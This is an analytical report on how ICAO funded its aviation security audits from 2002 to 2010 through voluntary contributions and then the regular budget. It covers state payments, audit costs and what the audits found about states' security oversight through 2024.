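The $15.4 million that the ministers requested in February 2002 was for all 13 projects in the Plan of Action. ICAO's *Developments Since the 33rd Session of the Assembly* (2004) gives the breakdown that the ministers left out. The plan's first budget, for 2002–2004, was $17.1 million, of which $4.2 million, about a quarter, was for the audits. For 2005–2007 ICAO budgeted $20.1 million, including $8.5 million for the audits. Money for all the projects went through the same group of trust funds, so a shortfall in contributions threatened the audits as well as the other projects.

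### How ICAO set each state's share

ICAO calculated that it needed to raise about $15.9 million for 2005–2007, which was the $20.1 million budget minus the $4.2 million it expected to have left from the previous three years. It divided this into three yearly requests and applied the percentages from the assessment scale to each.

In October 2004 the Assembly unanimously adopted Resolution A35-10, which endorsed the budget, rounded to $20 million, but only urged states to pay. On 29 December the Secretary General asked states in a confidential letter for $5.2 million for 2005. A state that did not contribute owed ICAO nothing and kept its vote, although in a paper for the next Assembly, ICAO (2007) described the suggested contributions as "payable" and their total as "assessed", as if they were ordinary dues.

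In its request for 2008, ICAO sought $4.6 million to close a gap in the plan's funding for 2008–2010, when the regular budget was to cover only about half of the cost. It asked the United States for $1.15 million, Japan for $559,360 and Germany for $325,680. Two-thirds of the membership, 126 states, had the minimum share of 0.06 per cent, or $2,760 each. Together they would have paid about $348,000, less than a third of the American share.

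ICAO proposed to put this request in the same letter as the bill for the regular budget. The draft resolution in ICAO's *Draft Text for the Report on Agenda Item 15* (2007) likewise urged states to pay "preferably as part of their 2008 assessment". This could help with governments that had misplaced the separate letter, or whose finance ministries paid only what appeared on the annual bill, but not with those that had decided not to pay.

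ICAO also assumed in its 2008 request that every state would pay in full, although unrestricted contributions in 2005 and 2006 had come to only 57 per cent of the amount requested. According to the accounts it gave the 2010 Assembly, ICAO received C$1.9 million in voluntary contributions for aviation security in 2008, including earmarked ones. That was about 35 per cent of the C$5.3 million at which it had valued its request. Another C$3.6 million arrived in 2009, so much of the money came a year late.

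### Six years of accounts

ICAO's figures for the whole plan, in millions of US dollars, were as follows. ICAO estimated the 2007 figures during that year.

| Year | Suggested contributions | Received, unrestricted | Received, earmarked | Total received as share of request | Spent | Balance at year end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 | 3.94 | 3.34 | 0.47 | 96.8% | 1.05 | 4.41 |
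| 2003 | 5.24 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 77.1% | 2.51 | 7.41 |
| 2004 | 6.24 | 3.38 | 0.62 | 64.1% | 4.35 | 7.68 |
| 2005 | 5.20 | 3.43 | 0.71 | 79.6% | 4.74 | 7.55 |
| 2006 | 5.30 | 2.61 | 0.96 | 67.3% | 4.16 | 7.25 |
| 2007 (estimate) | 5.35 | 3.21 | no estimate | 60.0% | 5.12 | 4.75 |

The balances also reflect interest, transfers between funds and $1.4 million that ICAO already held at the start of 2002.

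States' contributions changed little in the first three years, from $3.8 million in 2002 to $4.0 million in both 2003 and 2004. The share of ICAO's request that they covered fell from almost all in 2002 to 64 per cent in 2004, because ICAO raised the request by 59 per cent over those two years. Contributions later declined, to $3.6 million in 2006.

In 2003, unrestricted contributions dropped to 38 per cent of the request, while earmarked contributions more than quadrupled and made up slightly over half of all the money received. The accounts do not show whether some donors switched from one kind to the other. ICAO could not use the earmarked money as freely, so the total for that year, 77 per cent of the request, overstates how fully the request was met.

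### A surplus with no security

At the end of 2004 ICAO held $7.7 million for the plan, almost as much as the $7.9 million it had spent in the previous three years. It had received about $11.9 million from states in that time. The rest of the money came from the balance at the start, $1.2 million in interest and other income, and $1.1 million in transfers, nearly all from the account for old debts.

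The surplus arose mainly because the work started slowly. ICAO spent only $338,000 on the audits in 2002, when it set up the unit and made its first visits, and $1.2 million in 2003. Other projects were slower still. The first budget included $1.9 million for security officers in ICAO's regional offices and $1.2 million for regional training centres. By the end of 2003, ICAO had spent $27,547 on the officers and $21,252 on the centres.

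ICAO planned to catch up in 2004 and budgeted $7.1 million for the year, but spent $4.3 million. In September it still expected to end the year with $4.2 million in hand. It ended with almost $3.5 million more than that, and the underspending accounts for about four-fifths of the difference.

ICAO had used the $4.2 million forecast to set the requests for 2005–2007. The Secretary General promised in the letter that the Council would review the actual balance early in 2005. But ICAO then asked for $15.85 million over the three years, practically the same as before, although on paper it needed only about $12.4 million. There was a case for asking for more, because states had paid 77 per cent of the requests for 2002–2004, and the same share of $15.85 million would be $12.2 million, close to the amount needed. Whether ICAO reasoned this way is unknown, but a government that paid its full share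 was in effect covering for those that did not.

ICAO started 2004 with $7.4 million, but in July it told the Assembly that it had not yet secured funding for the full first cycle of audits. By then it had audited 45 of its 188 members. The audits were to run to the end of 2007, and the balance at the end of 2004 would have lasted about 14 months at the rate of spending planned for 2005–2007.

Staff were the hardest item to fund through voluntary contributions. The 2005–2007 audit budget included $5.0 million for ten professional and six support posts. A surplus can cover a training course because the course ends, but a permanent post requires a salary for many years, and ICAO could not require anyone to pay for the later ones. If it filled the posts permanently and donors stopped paying, it would have to dismiss people or find their salaries elsewhere. But if it waited for firm commitments,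 it could not carry out the work, and the unspent money would make its next appeal less convincing.

Donors had also earmarked some of the balance for particular uses. Earmarked contributions made up about a quarter of what states gave from 2002 to 2006, but according to ICAO they paid for only about 15 per cent of spending. If that percentage held in every year, roughly $2.3 million of the $7.25 million in hand at the end of 2006 was earmarked.

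ICAO needed a reserve because contributions arrived late in the year. By June 2007 it had received less than $526,000 of the $5.35 million it had requested, about 10 per cent, although it expected to spend over $400,000 a month. By 22 September, the date of the Executive Committee's draft report to the Assembly, it had collected 32 per cent. The committee noted that the forecast for the following years depended on collecting at least 65 per cent. It asked states to make pledges in advance and honour them early in 2008 so that ICAO could plan.

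The balance shrank from 2005 because spending exceeded contributions every year. In 2006 and again in 2007, the Council also approved a transfer of $530,000 from the fund to the regular programme. The 2006 transfer equalled a fifth of that year's unrestricted contributions. ICAO gave no reason for the transfers in its paper to the Assembly. One possible explanation is that the regular budget had been covering some of the plan's overheads. ICAO's *Financial Statements and Report of the External Auditor* (2004) describes an arrangement under which the regular budget paid any administrative and support costs that the trust funds did not provide for.

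### Who paid and who did not

ICAO published a list of what each state had paid by 10 September 2004 towards the requests for 2002–2004, and only 53 states were on it. They had contributed $10.9 million, or 71 per cent of the $15.4 million requested, and the United States had given a third of that. The table shows the seven largest contributors to the plan, along with South Korea, China and the states that were not on the list.

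| State | Suggested, 2002–2004 | Paid by 10 September 2004 | Share paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | $3,854,000 | $3,660,745 | 95% |
| Japan | $2,213,661 | $1,606,640 | 73% |
| France | $820,160 | $1,300,800 | 159% |
| United Kingdom | $818,618 | $758,837 | 93% |
| Italy | $574,489 | $570,000 | 99% |
| Germany | $1,175,578 | $488,674 | 42% |
| Netherlands | $299,003 | $414,883 | 139% |
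| South Korea | $340,346 | $253,000 | 74% |
| China | $216,360 | $82,968 | 38% |
| 135 states not on the list | about $2,540,000 | 0 | 0% |

Free-riding seems to have been common, since 135 states, or 72 per cent of ICAO's members, paid nothing into the voluntary fund while still benefiting from safer flights. But those states accounted for only $2.5 million of the missing money. States that had paid something, but less than their share, were short by almost exactly as much, and Germany and Japan were responsible for half of that.

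ICAO wrote in 2007 that not all states had been "able" to contribute, which is probably true of some of the poorest. But Ghana, Togo and Vanuatu each paid at least the $9,250 suggested for them, while Singapore had paid 32 per cent of its share and Norway 42 per cent. Ten states, among them Austria, Ireland, Saudi Arabia and Uganda, had paid 26 per cent. The 2002 request was the same percentage of the three-year total, so these states had most likely paid the first year's request and not the next two. Inattention, or a judgement that one payment was enough, seems a likelier explanation than poverty.

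The list understates what some states contributed. It covers only money, so it would omit a government that had lent auditors but given no money. It also dates from before the end of the period, and states paid nearly $0.5 million more by the end of the year. Spain is not on the list, but in 2010 ICAO named it among the plan's major contributors.

In 2003 ICAO collected 95 per cent of that year's assessed contributions by 31 December, compared with 77 per cent of its voluntary request. The gap is modest, considering that no state could be penalized for refusing the voluntary request. It would have been much wider without the United States, which had paid almost in full. A fund like this can do fairly well for years and then lose a third of its income through a single decision by the United States.

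Some of the states that did not pay may also not have been free-riding. An audit gave a poor state a list of security problems that were expensive to fix, and FlightGlobal had pointed out in 2002 that such a state's airlines faced little danger. Its government could reasonably see the audits as something that richer countries wanted done to it. Declining to pay for that is different from benefiting from a service that others pay for, though the effect on ICAO's accounts is the same.

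### Lent staff

From the beginning, ICAO needed people as much as money. FlightGlobal wrote just after the ministerial conference that ICAO would depend on states with security expertise for its core training staff and first audit teams. In July 2004, 63 states had auditors on ICAO's roster, ten more than had paid into the fund by that September.

A later ICAO policy on secondment covers experts whom governments and other institutions offer "at no or little cost to ICAO". ICAO's accounts for the plan do not include the salaries that employers kept paying the experts they lent.

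Contributions of money and staff could also be hard to tell apart. In 2009 ICAO kept separate security funds for the United States, the United Kingdom and a Korean expert. The United States put C$528,000 into its fund that year, and ICAO spent C$396,000 from it on staff and experts. ICAO spent another C$142,000 from the Korean fund on staff. It recorded these contributions as cash, but they bought much the same thing as a secondment, and the donor kept a say in what the money was for.

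In 2010, ICAO named 11 major contributors of money and staff since 2002: Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. It did not rank them or distinguish money from staff. All 11 were rich countries, and seven were European. Germany, which paid 42 per cent of its share, may have been included because it also lent staff, or only because its share was so large that 42 per cent was still a lot of money.

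### Did donors get influence?

Donors had their own reasons to pay. The Government of Canada's *International Civil Aviation Organization Universal Security Audit Programme* (2005) reports that Canada provided leadership, funding, personnel and technical assistance, and that taking part contributed directly to the country's own aviation security policy objectives. Canadian airliners land at foreign airports, and an ICAO team can get into places where a Canadian inspector might not be welcome.

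Donors could influence how their money was used by earmarking it. The earmarked share of contributions was 12 per cent in 2002, 50 per cent in 2003 and 15 per cent in 2004, and had risen to 27 per cent by 2006. Some donors evidently continued to earmark their contributions despite the ministers' appeal for unrestricted money.

Influence over the audits themselves would be more serious, but there is little evidence about it. ICAO did not obviously favour states that paid or avoid auditing those that did not. At least 29 of the first 45 states it audited, including Bangladesh, Egypt, Israel, Jamaica and Poland, were not on the list of contributors in September 2004.

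The order of visits gives little support to the idea that donors used their position to put off their own audits. Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan were all absent from those first 45, but ICAO still had more than 140 states to visit. It also had to fit its schedule around European security audits, which could explain why France, Germany and Italy were not audited sooner. China, which had paid 38 per cent of its share, had three airports audited in May 2004. The order of visits cannot show whether lent auditors went easier on some states than on others, and the audit reports are confidential.

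### What an audit cost

ICAO spent about $21.9 million on the whole plan from 2002 to 2007, including its estimate for 2007, and carried out 182 audits in the first cycle. That is about $120,000 per audit, which is an upper limit on the average cost to the fund because the total also includes the other 12 projects. If the two transfers to the regular programme repaid overheads, adding them would raise the figure to about $126,000.

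ICAO's budgets give a closer estimate of the cost per audit. For 2005–2007, ICAO planned 40 audits a year and budgeted $8.5 million for them, or $71,000 each. About $42,000 of that was for ICAO's own staff, $29,000 for the audit missions and a few hundred dollars for equipment. The average over the whole cycle is nearly the same. ICAO spent $1.6 million on audits in 2002 and 2003 and budgeted $2.7 million for 2004. Adding the $8.5 million for 2005–2007 gives $12.8 million, or about $71,000 for each of the 182 audits.

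Actual spending was probably lower than that, since the plan as a whole ran well under budget from 2004 onwards. But auditor training and translation had their own budget lines, and some of those costs belong to the audits. About $70,000 seems a fair guess for what the fund paid per audit.

The guess leaves out what others contributed. If states lent three of the four auditors for a typical eight-day audit, they supplied 24 working days per audit and about 4,400 over the whole cycle, or 20 years of one person's work. At an assumed salary of $500 a day, this would have added $12,000 to the cost of each audit, not counting time spent on preparation, travel or writing the report. The guess also omits overheads that the regular budget paid and did not recover, and the hours that the audited state's own officials spent on questionnaires, escorts and corrective action plans.

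Even so, the security audits were not expensive by ICAO's standards. For its safety audits in 2005–2007, ICAO planned to visit about 32 states a year at a total cost of $8.6 million, or roughly $90,000 per visit.

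## The move into the regular budget, 2004–2013

In February 2002 the ministers had asked ICAO to seek regular funding for the audits "as soon as possible". The Assembly sets the budget every three years, so ICAO had only three chances to do this in the rest of the decade. It left the whole Plan of Action out of the regular budget in 2004, included slightly less than half of the cost in 2007, and added the rest in 2010.

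### 2004: a core programme left out of the budget

ICAO considered moving some of the security audits' costs into the 2005–2007 budget but dropped the idea because of its "difficult financial situation", according to its progress report on the audits. In his letter presenting ICAO's *Draft Programme Budget of the Organization for 2005, 2006 and 2007* (2004), Kotaite told the Assembly that the safety audits and the Plan of Action were now both core programmes. The draft budget included $7.6 million for the safety audits, which covered most of their cost. It left out the Plan of Action, including $8.5 million for the security audits, because of what Kotaite called "budgetary constraints".

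The main constraint was the exchange rate. ICAO set its budget in US dollars but paid many of its bills in Canadian dollars. Its 2002–2004 budget had assumed a rate of C$1.54 to the US dollar, but by September 2004 the rate was C$1.32, so each US dollar bought 14 per cent less in Montreal. The September update of the *Draft Programme Budget* came to $199.6 million, which was $24.8 million more than for the previous three years, and exchange rates accounted for almost $19 million of the increase. ICAO therefore had to ask for nearly as much extra money to continue its existing work as the whole Plan of Action would cost ($20.05 million).

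ICAO had also run out of spare cash. In the previous two budget periods it had used accumulated surpluses to hold down assessments and pay for parts of the safety audits, but in 2003 it ran a modest deficit. It took $1 million from the account for old debts and had to raise most of the rest from states. Even after a final round of cuts, assessments for 2005 came to $58.5 million, 16 per cent more than for 2003. Including the security audits would have raised the September figure for assessments by another 5 per cent, and including the whole Plan of Action by 11 per cent.

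Five members of the Council (Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) reserved their positions on the draft budget. Germany objected only to the $2.6 million that the September update had added. All six then sat on the 14-member working group that the Assembly's Administrative Commission asked to look for savings. According to ICAO's *Report of the Budget Working Group on Agenda Items 39.1 and 39.2* (2004), some members thought that ICAO spent too much on administration, while the Secretariat warned that further substantial cuts there would harm its services. After a long debate, the group recommended cutting the budget by $2.55 million, which almost cancelled the September increase. It told the Secretary General to spare safety, security and environmental work, but this did not protect the security audits because they were not in the budget.

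The five states that reserved their positions were willing to pay for aviation security. According to ICAO's list of contributions, they had supplied 60 per cent of what states had paid into the voluntary fund by September 2004. Under ICAO's suggested shares, which followed the assessment scale, they would have paid 49 per cent of the same sum. As a group, they would therefore have paid less for the same programme if ICAO had made every state pay its share.

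ICAO did not record why the five reserved their positions, and they were objecting to the budget as a whole, not to the audits. But a government might prefer voluntary contributions, even though they are more expensive, because each one commits it for only one year and one purpose, whereas a larger regular budget tends to become the starting point for the next one.

The safety audits had lost the surplus money that had been paying for their expansion, which is probably why they entered the regular budget before the security audits. The security audits still had donors, and ICAO expected to have $4.2 million left in the voluntary fund at the end of the year. These unspent contributions may have made the Council less willing to pay for the security audits from the regular budget.

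In Resolution A35-10, the Assembly called for ICAO to integrate funding for the audits into the regular budget "progressively, and as soon as possible". The Secretariat had also asked the Assembly to make the audits a priority in the 2008–2010 budget.

### 2007: slightly less than half

ICAO estimated that the Plan of Action would cost $17.9 million for 2008–2010. This was less than it had budgeted for the previous three years, but 28 per cent more than the approximately $14.0 million it was on course to spend over that period. Each year, ICAO planned to carry out about 30 audits in the second cycle and about 40 follow-up visits to states it had audited in the first.

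By this time the regular budget was capped. ICAO said it could fit at most $8.6 million, or 47.9 per cent of the plan's cost, under the cap. It would have to find the other $9.3 million from the balance of the voluntary fund and from new contributions.

ICAO expected its spending of voluntary money to fall from $4.1 million in 2008 to $3.2 million in 2009 and $2.0 million in 2010. It put the total cost at about $6 million a year, so the regular budget's share would rise from roughly a third in 2008 to two-thirds in 2010.

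The Council's draft resolution also included a request for the Secretary General to make "specific proposals for a full integration" in the 2011–2013 budget. The Executive Committee kept this request in the text it sent to the Assembly, which adopted the text as Resolution A36-18. The resolution required the Secretary General to make proposals but did not commit states to accepting them.

### What ICAO moved first

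The Council's paper for the 2007 Assembly broke down the $17.9 million by unit. The figures below are in thousands of US dollars.

| Unit | Total cost | Regular budget | Voluntary money | Share in regular budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security audit section | 7,842 | 5,205 | 2,637 | 66% |
| Audit coordination and reporting | 2,155 | 796 | 1,359 | 37% |
| Office of the head of the audit branch | 2,139 | 850 | 1,289 | 40% |
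| Office of the head of the assistance branch | 1,490 | 623 | 867 | 42% |
| Security section of the assistance branch | 1,927 | 292 | 1,635 | 15% |
| Regional security officers | 1,395 | 477 | 918 | 34% |
| Standards and guidance | 948 | 328 | 620 | 35% |
| Total | 17,896 | 8,571 | 9,325 | 48% |

The audit section received 61 per cent of all the regular budget money, which covered two-thirds of its costs. The regular budget covered only 27 per cent of the two assistance units' combined costs, all of it for salaries. Voluntary contributions paid for all of the assistance branch's travel and other running costs, about $1.8 million.

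ICAO gave priority to salaries across the whole plan, moving 62 per cent of staff costs into the regular budget but only 37 per cent of mission costs and 7 per cent of other costs. This made sense because permanent posts were the hardest to fund from voluntary contributions.

Salaries were also a larger part of the audit section's costs than of the assistance units', which explains some, but not most, of the difference in the share that the regular budget covered. If ICAO had applied the same three percentages to every unit, the regular budget would have covered 50 per cent of the audit section's costs and 40 per cent of the assistance units'. The actual gap was about four times as large, so ICAO must have favoured the audits.

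It did not explain this choice. One likely reason is that every member had agreed to be audited, and ICAO could hardly stop halfway through a cycle if donors stopped paying. Assistance went only to some states and could be provided in other ways. The United States, for example, told the 2007 Assembly that it already gave other members security training and assistance through its own arrangements. Another possible reason is that ICAO's coordinated assistance programme may have had few established posts to move, since it was set up only in March 2006 and reorganized in June 2007.

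ICAO's security audits had more secure funding than its work helping states fix the problems the audits found. If voluntary contributions had fallen short, the audits could have continued while the assistance missions stopped. That would have hurt poor states most, because they had the most trouble correcting deficiencies on their own.

### The transfers of 2006 and 2007

The two transfers of $530,000 from the voluntary fund to the regular programme remain unexplained. According to a note to the accounts, the Council approved both in a single decision at its 176th session. Because the amounts were equal and approved together, the transfers look more like a planned charge than a response to a sudden cash shortage.

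A charge for overheads is still the most plausible explanation for the two transfers, but they came to $1.06 million, while the plan's budget for 2005–2007 included only $770,000 for finance, translation and other administrative work. Either ICAO had underestimated the overheads or the transfers also paid for something else.

The regular budget was short of money at the time. In 2004 the working group recommended cutting it by about $851,000 a year, and each transfer would have offset 62 per cent of that cut. There is no evidence that the Council intended the transfers to do this. If it did, donors who had paid for aviation security were helping to cover a gap left by states that wanted a smaller budget, and some of those states were donors themselves.

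### 2010: full integration

Council President Roberto Kobeh González told the 2010 Assembly that the draft budget for 2011–2013 included "the full integration of the Aviation Security Plan of Action". The Administrative Commission supported the draft, according to ICAO's *Report of the Administrative Commission on the General Section of Its Report* (2010). Some delegations still wanted ICAO to seek voluntary donations for activities the budget might not cover.

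Security received C$41.0 million, or 15 per cent, of the C$273.1 million budget. ICAO authorized another C$7.5 million that it could finance without raising assessments, but only C$220,000 of this was for security.

At the exchange rate ICAO used in 2007, the $17.9 million for the Plan of Action in 2008–2010 was worth C$20.6 million. The C$41.0 million budgeted for security from 2011 was about twice as much, but the two figures cover different things. By 2010 ICAO had arranged its budget around three objectives (safety, security, and the environment together with the development of air transport), and the C$41.0 million was for the whole security objective. It presumably included security work outside the Plan of Action, some of which the regular budget had been paying for since before 2004, but it left out programme support and management, which had separate lines. The budget also gave no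 separate figure for the audits, so it does not show whether they received more money than before.

Before 2011, the regular budget was already paying for nearly all the audit costs, apart from the salaries of experts lent to ICAO. The 2010 decision on "full integration" therefore changed less for the auditors than the phrase suggests. Of the roughly C$1.7 million that ICAO expected to spend from its main voluntary security fund in 2010, only 3 per cent was for the audit section and 8 per cent for audit coordination and reporting. Half was for assistance and a third for security policy.

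Money for the regular budget could still arrive late. In the three years before the 2010 Assembly, the assessments ICAO had received by September fell short of its estimated payments by an average of 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in the previous three years. ICAO could pay its auditors while it waited because the regular programme had a reserve of $6.0 million, and ICAO could also borrow up to $3.0 million with the approval of the Council's Finance Committee.

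### A new strategy and a new appeal

In June 2010 the Council proposed a successor to the Plan of Action, the ICAO Comprehensive Aviation Security Strategy for 2011–2016. The Council considered the main elements of the old plan complete, including the programme of compulsory audits. The new strategy covered seven areas of work, including new threats, information sharing, security culture and the mutual recognition of security measures. The Council also wanted ICAO to do more to help states correct the problems the audits had found.

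The regular budget was to pay for the strategy's core activities, as authorized by two 2007 resolutions, A36-18 and A36-20. ICAO also asked donors for a further C$4.8 million for 2011–2013, none of it for the audits. Of this, C$4.2 million was for assistance, including three posts, visits by senior officials, regional assistance teams and training, and C$0.6 million was for an expert to follow research on security technology.

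The assistance was for 30 to 40 states that had unresolved significant security concerns or that ICAO had referred to its Audit Results Review Board. Audits alone had achieved the least in these states. The Council had made assistance the main change in its new strategy but still depended on donors for much of the work.

ICAO proposed to cover part of the C$4.8 million for the new activities with the C$2.6 million it expected to have left over from the Plan of Action at the end of 2010. Canada had also provided C$1.5 million. If Canada's money was not already part of the expected surplus, ICAO had about 85 per cent of what it wanted before the new budget period began.

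### Why it took nine years

Almost nine years passed between the ministers' request and January 2011, when the fully integrated budget began. ICAO attributed the delay to exchange rates and the lack of a cash surplus in 2004, and to the cap in 2007. These financial constraints explain part of the delay, but states could have made room for the whole plan by raising the cap or cutting other work. ICAO's papers show that security did not have enough priority to displace other programmes, even after ICAO had called it a core programme.

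The budget calendar lengthened the delay, because a government that changed its mind in 2005 would have had to wait until 2008 to see any effect.

It is harder to say why integration succeeded in 2010, because ICAO did not explain why the money was available then but not earlier. Donor fatigue is one possible explanation, although donors were still contributing to the fund. Their contributions for 2008 and 2009 together, including earmarked money, slightly exceeded what ICAO had requested for 2008 alone. Donors' late payments were a good reason to want regular funding, but that reason already existed before 2010.

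The attempted bombing of an airliner on 25 December 2009 brought aviation security back to the attention of ministers. ICAO held conferences in Mexico City, Tokyo, Abuja and Abu Dhabi, and the 2010 Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration on aviation security. In *From words to results on global aviation security*, Marriott (2011), then ICAO's chief of aviation security, called the attack the catalyst for the declaration. The Assembly had asked for proposals to integrate the plan more than two years before the attack, so the attack cannot explain why ICAO set out to do so. It may have discouraged governments from cutting security when they approved the budget.

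Completing the first cycle of audits in 2007 probably also helped the move into the regular budget. When the Assembly voted in 2004, ICAO had carried out only about a quarter of the audits and could not be sure that every state would cooperate. By 2010 it had finished one cycle and was well into another, so governments could see that the audits were a permanent activity with fairly predictable costs. But ICAO had proposed putting nearly half of the plan into the regular budget before the first cycle ended, so it did not need a complete cycle to begin the move.

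The most persuasive explanation is that the final step was small. In 2004 the whole Plan of Action would have added 10 per cent to the regular budget, which exchange rates were already pushing up. By 2010 ICAO had been reducing the voluntary share for three years. If it kept to its 2007 forecast, only about $2.0 million a year in voluntary funding remained, less than 3 per cent of the regular budget for 2011. Governments that would have resisted the full cost at once had already accepted most of it.

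## What the audits found and whether security improved

By January 2011, when ICAO began paying the full cost of the audits from its regular budget, it had audited nearly all of its members once and was more than halfway through a second round. According to ICAO's figures, states corrected many faults within about two years of their first audit. Since 2013, however, the average score for states' oversight of security has risen by less than three percentage points, and auditors still find most of the national weaknesses they reported in 2007.

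### Which states ICAO reached

In the first cycle, from 2002 to 2007, ICAO audited 181 member states and one special administrative region. It could not audit the other nine members because of the United Nations' security ratings for travel there. ICAO made 172 follow-up visits between 2005 and 2009.

In the second cycle, ICAO audited 177 states and Macao, a special administrative region of China, and assessed the European Commission's inspection system. It again left out dangerous places, and also some states that it thought needed assistance first. Both groups probably had worse security than average, so this cycle's global averages are likely slightly too favourable.

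By the end of 2024 ICAO had results for 188 of its 193 members.

### What the first round found

In 2004, after 45 audits, ICAO reported that several of the difficulties it found came from Amendment 10 to Annex 17. The amendment had applied only since July 2002, so some states were failing standards they had had little time to adopt.

ICAO published a fuller analysis in August 2007, covering 162 of its 190 members at the time. It sorted the results into three grades. "No recommendation" meant that the auditors had nothing to correct. A state that had a national security programme but had not updated it needed "minor enhancements", and a state with no programme needed "major improvements". For the standards on national organization and administration, 34 per cent of results were graded "no recommendation", 49 per cent "minor enhancements" and 18 per cent "major improvements" (the total is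 101 because of rounding).

ICAO named four main weaknesses at the national level:

- The authority responsible for security often had too few staff and too little power to make airports correct faults.
- Many states had no adequate scheme for certifying the people who screened passengers and baggage.
- Many had no comprehensive security training programme.
- Almost every state had a national security programme, but in many it was out of date or still a draft.

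Airport staff often failed to enforce the rules on who could enter restricted areas, including the rule on displaying identity cards. The quality of passenger screening varied widely between states, and auditors commonly found gaps in the checks on cargo bound for passenger flights. ICAO divided the airport standards into seven subjects. Depending on the subject, 10 to 21 per cent of results showed a need for major improvements.

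Rich states had gaps in their security too. According to CTV News' *Air industry quietly rebukes Canada over security*, ICAO's 2005 audit of Canada, which included Toronto's Pearson airport, called for stronger controls on cargo. Some training programmes for airlines and cargo handlers were incomplete, and Canada had no written requirement for secure storage of mishandled baggage. Canada was one of the main supporters of the audits, so a lack of interest in security is unlikely to explain these gaps.

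The Canadian case also shows how hard it is to trace an audit's effect. By the time the report became public, the federal government had budgeted $26 million to design and test cargo security measures, and a Canadian advisory panel had called cargo perhaps the most significant gap in the system. ICAO's audit may have prompted some of this activity or only confirmed what Canadian officials already knew.

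### Testing the improvement in 74 states

ICAO's best evidence of progress comes from its follow-up visits. It had made 77 by the end of July 2007 and published before-and-after results for 74 states. The table shows those states' results for national organization and administration. The last row, calculated from ICAO's figures, shows the first-audit results of the other 88 states in its analysis.

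| Group | No recommendation | Minor enhancements | Major improvements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 74 revisited states, first audit | 31% | 51% | 18% |
| 74 revisited states, follow-up visit | 55% | 38% | 7% |
| All 162 states, first audit | 34% | 49% | 18% |
| Other 88 states, first audit | about 37% | about 47% | about 18% |

Airports improved as well. At the first audit, the share of results that needed no recommendation ranged from 18 to 36 per cent across the seven airport subjects. At the follow-up it ranged from 46 to 60 per cent.

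One reason for doubt is that a state could miss its follow-up visit because it had submitted no corrective action plan or had made too little progress with it. Leaving out the worst performers raises the average, but probably not by much. ICAO's 2004 schedule implied about 83 audits by July 2005, all due a follow-up by July 2007. If the nine states without a follow-up had stayed at 31 per cent, the average for all 83 would have been about 52 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the 74 that had one. Over the whole cycle, ICAO made only ten fewer follow-up visits than audits.

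ICAO also had no comparison group, because it planned to audit every state. States had their own reasons to improve after September 2001. They were spending more on equipment and still catching up with Amendment 10, so many would have done better in 2006 than in 2003 even without an audit.

The other 88 states serve as a rough comparison group. ICAO normally made follow-up visits in the second year after an audit, so most of these states probably had their first audit around the time ICAO was revisiting the 74. By then, they had had as long as the 74 to react to the attacks and adopt the new standards. Yet only about 37 per cent of their results needed no recommendation, against 55 per cent for the revisited states, and about 18 per cent required major improvements, against 7 per cent. If general progress explained the whole gain, the 88 should have scored much closer to 55 per cent.

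ICAO did not make this comparison, and it has weaknesses. The two groups contain different states. The 88 also knew an audit was coming and may have prepared for it, in which case some of their progress was due to the audits.

A bigger problem is that ICAO's regional offices, which normally made the follow-up visits, had both to check a state's corrective action plan and to help the state carry it out. They were grading work they had supported, on a list of faults the state had known about for more than a year. Some of the gap between 37 and 55 per cent may therefore reflect easier grading. Even so, the audits and the help that followed probably caused a substantial part of the improvement.

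ICAO did not publish the same breakdown for all 172 visits. It reported significant improvement overall but said substantial work remained. It also said progress varied between regions and often between neighbouring states.

### Oversight scores since 2013

Unlike the first cycle, the second produced a percentage for each of the eight critical elements of oversight. In 2013 ICAO reported an average shortfall of 30.7 per cent, which means that states had put an average of 69.3 per cent of the elements into effect. ICAO (2022) reported that this average was 71.9 per cent at the end of 2021.

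| Critical element | 2013 | 2021 | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legislation | 86.4% | 88.0% | +1.5 |
| Programmes and regulations | 78.4% | 85.0% | +6.6 |
| Designated authority | 85.0% | 86.8% | +1.8 |
| Staff qualifications and training | 66.6% | 67.9% | +1.3 |
| Guidance and tools | 64.9% | 68.6% | +3.7 |
| Certification and approval | 62.2% | 63.5% | +1.3 |
| Quality control | 52.4% | 53.2% | +0.8 |
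| Resolving security concerns | 58.5% | 62.0% | +3.5 |

States improved most on programmes and regulations, which mostly require writing documents, and least on quality control, which requires a government to keep sending inspectors to its own airports. By the end of 2024, ICAO put quality control at 55.6 per cent and the overall average at 72.0 per cent. Quality control had finally begun to improve, while the average had hardly changed.

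The rise of 2.7 points in 11 years is small, but it may understate how much states improved. ICAO keeps amending Annex 17, so a state has to improve just to keep the same score. The average also includes old results, since at least 25 of its 184 states still had scores from the second cycle at the end of 2021, and some of those scores could have been more than ten years old. Of the 17 audits that ICAO carried out in 2021, during the pandemic, 15 relied on documents.

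ICAO's other main score, for compliance with Annex 17, was 70.7 per cent at the end of 2024. It had been 66.9 per cent three years earlier, but ICAO changed the calculation in between and warned that the results could not be compared.

Neither score can be compared directly with the first-cycle results. In 2005, ICAO would have graded a state's security programme that needed a few corrections as a minor enhancement, between success and failure. Auditors now have no intermediate grade. The first-cycle figure for national organization would be 34 per cent if only results with no recommendation counted as a pass, and 83 per cent if minor enhancements also counted. The 2024 figure of 70.7 per cent lies between the two, so it could represent a large improvement or a decline. The standards have also changed since then, and the oversight score measures something that the first-cycle grades did not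 cover in the same way.

The auditors' descriptions are easier to compare over time, and they have changed little. At the end of 2024, a lack of qualified inspectors with enough legal power was still a significant obstacle in 39 per cent of audited states. About 48 per cent had not ensured that all screeners were certified, and 41 per cent had no effective training programme for their inspectors. In 62 per cent, airport security programmes lacked the detail needed to apply all the measures correctly. ICAO had already listed the first three problems among its main national findings in 2007.

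ICAO now wants 65 per cent of states to reach an oversight score of 75 per cent by 2027, and 80 per cent to do so by 2030. At the end of 2024, 87 states, or 45 per cent of the membership, scored above 75 per cent. Meeting the 2027 target would take about 39 more states.

### The gravest findings

The number of significant security concerns, ICAO's category for immediate risks, has risen. Seven were unresolved in four states in July 2013, and ICAO again counted seven, in three states, at the end of 2017. The total reached 19 in eight states by the end of 2021 and 24 in 11 states by the end of 2024.

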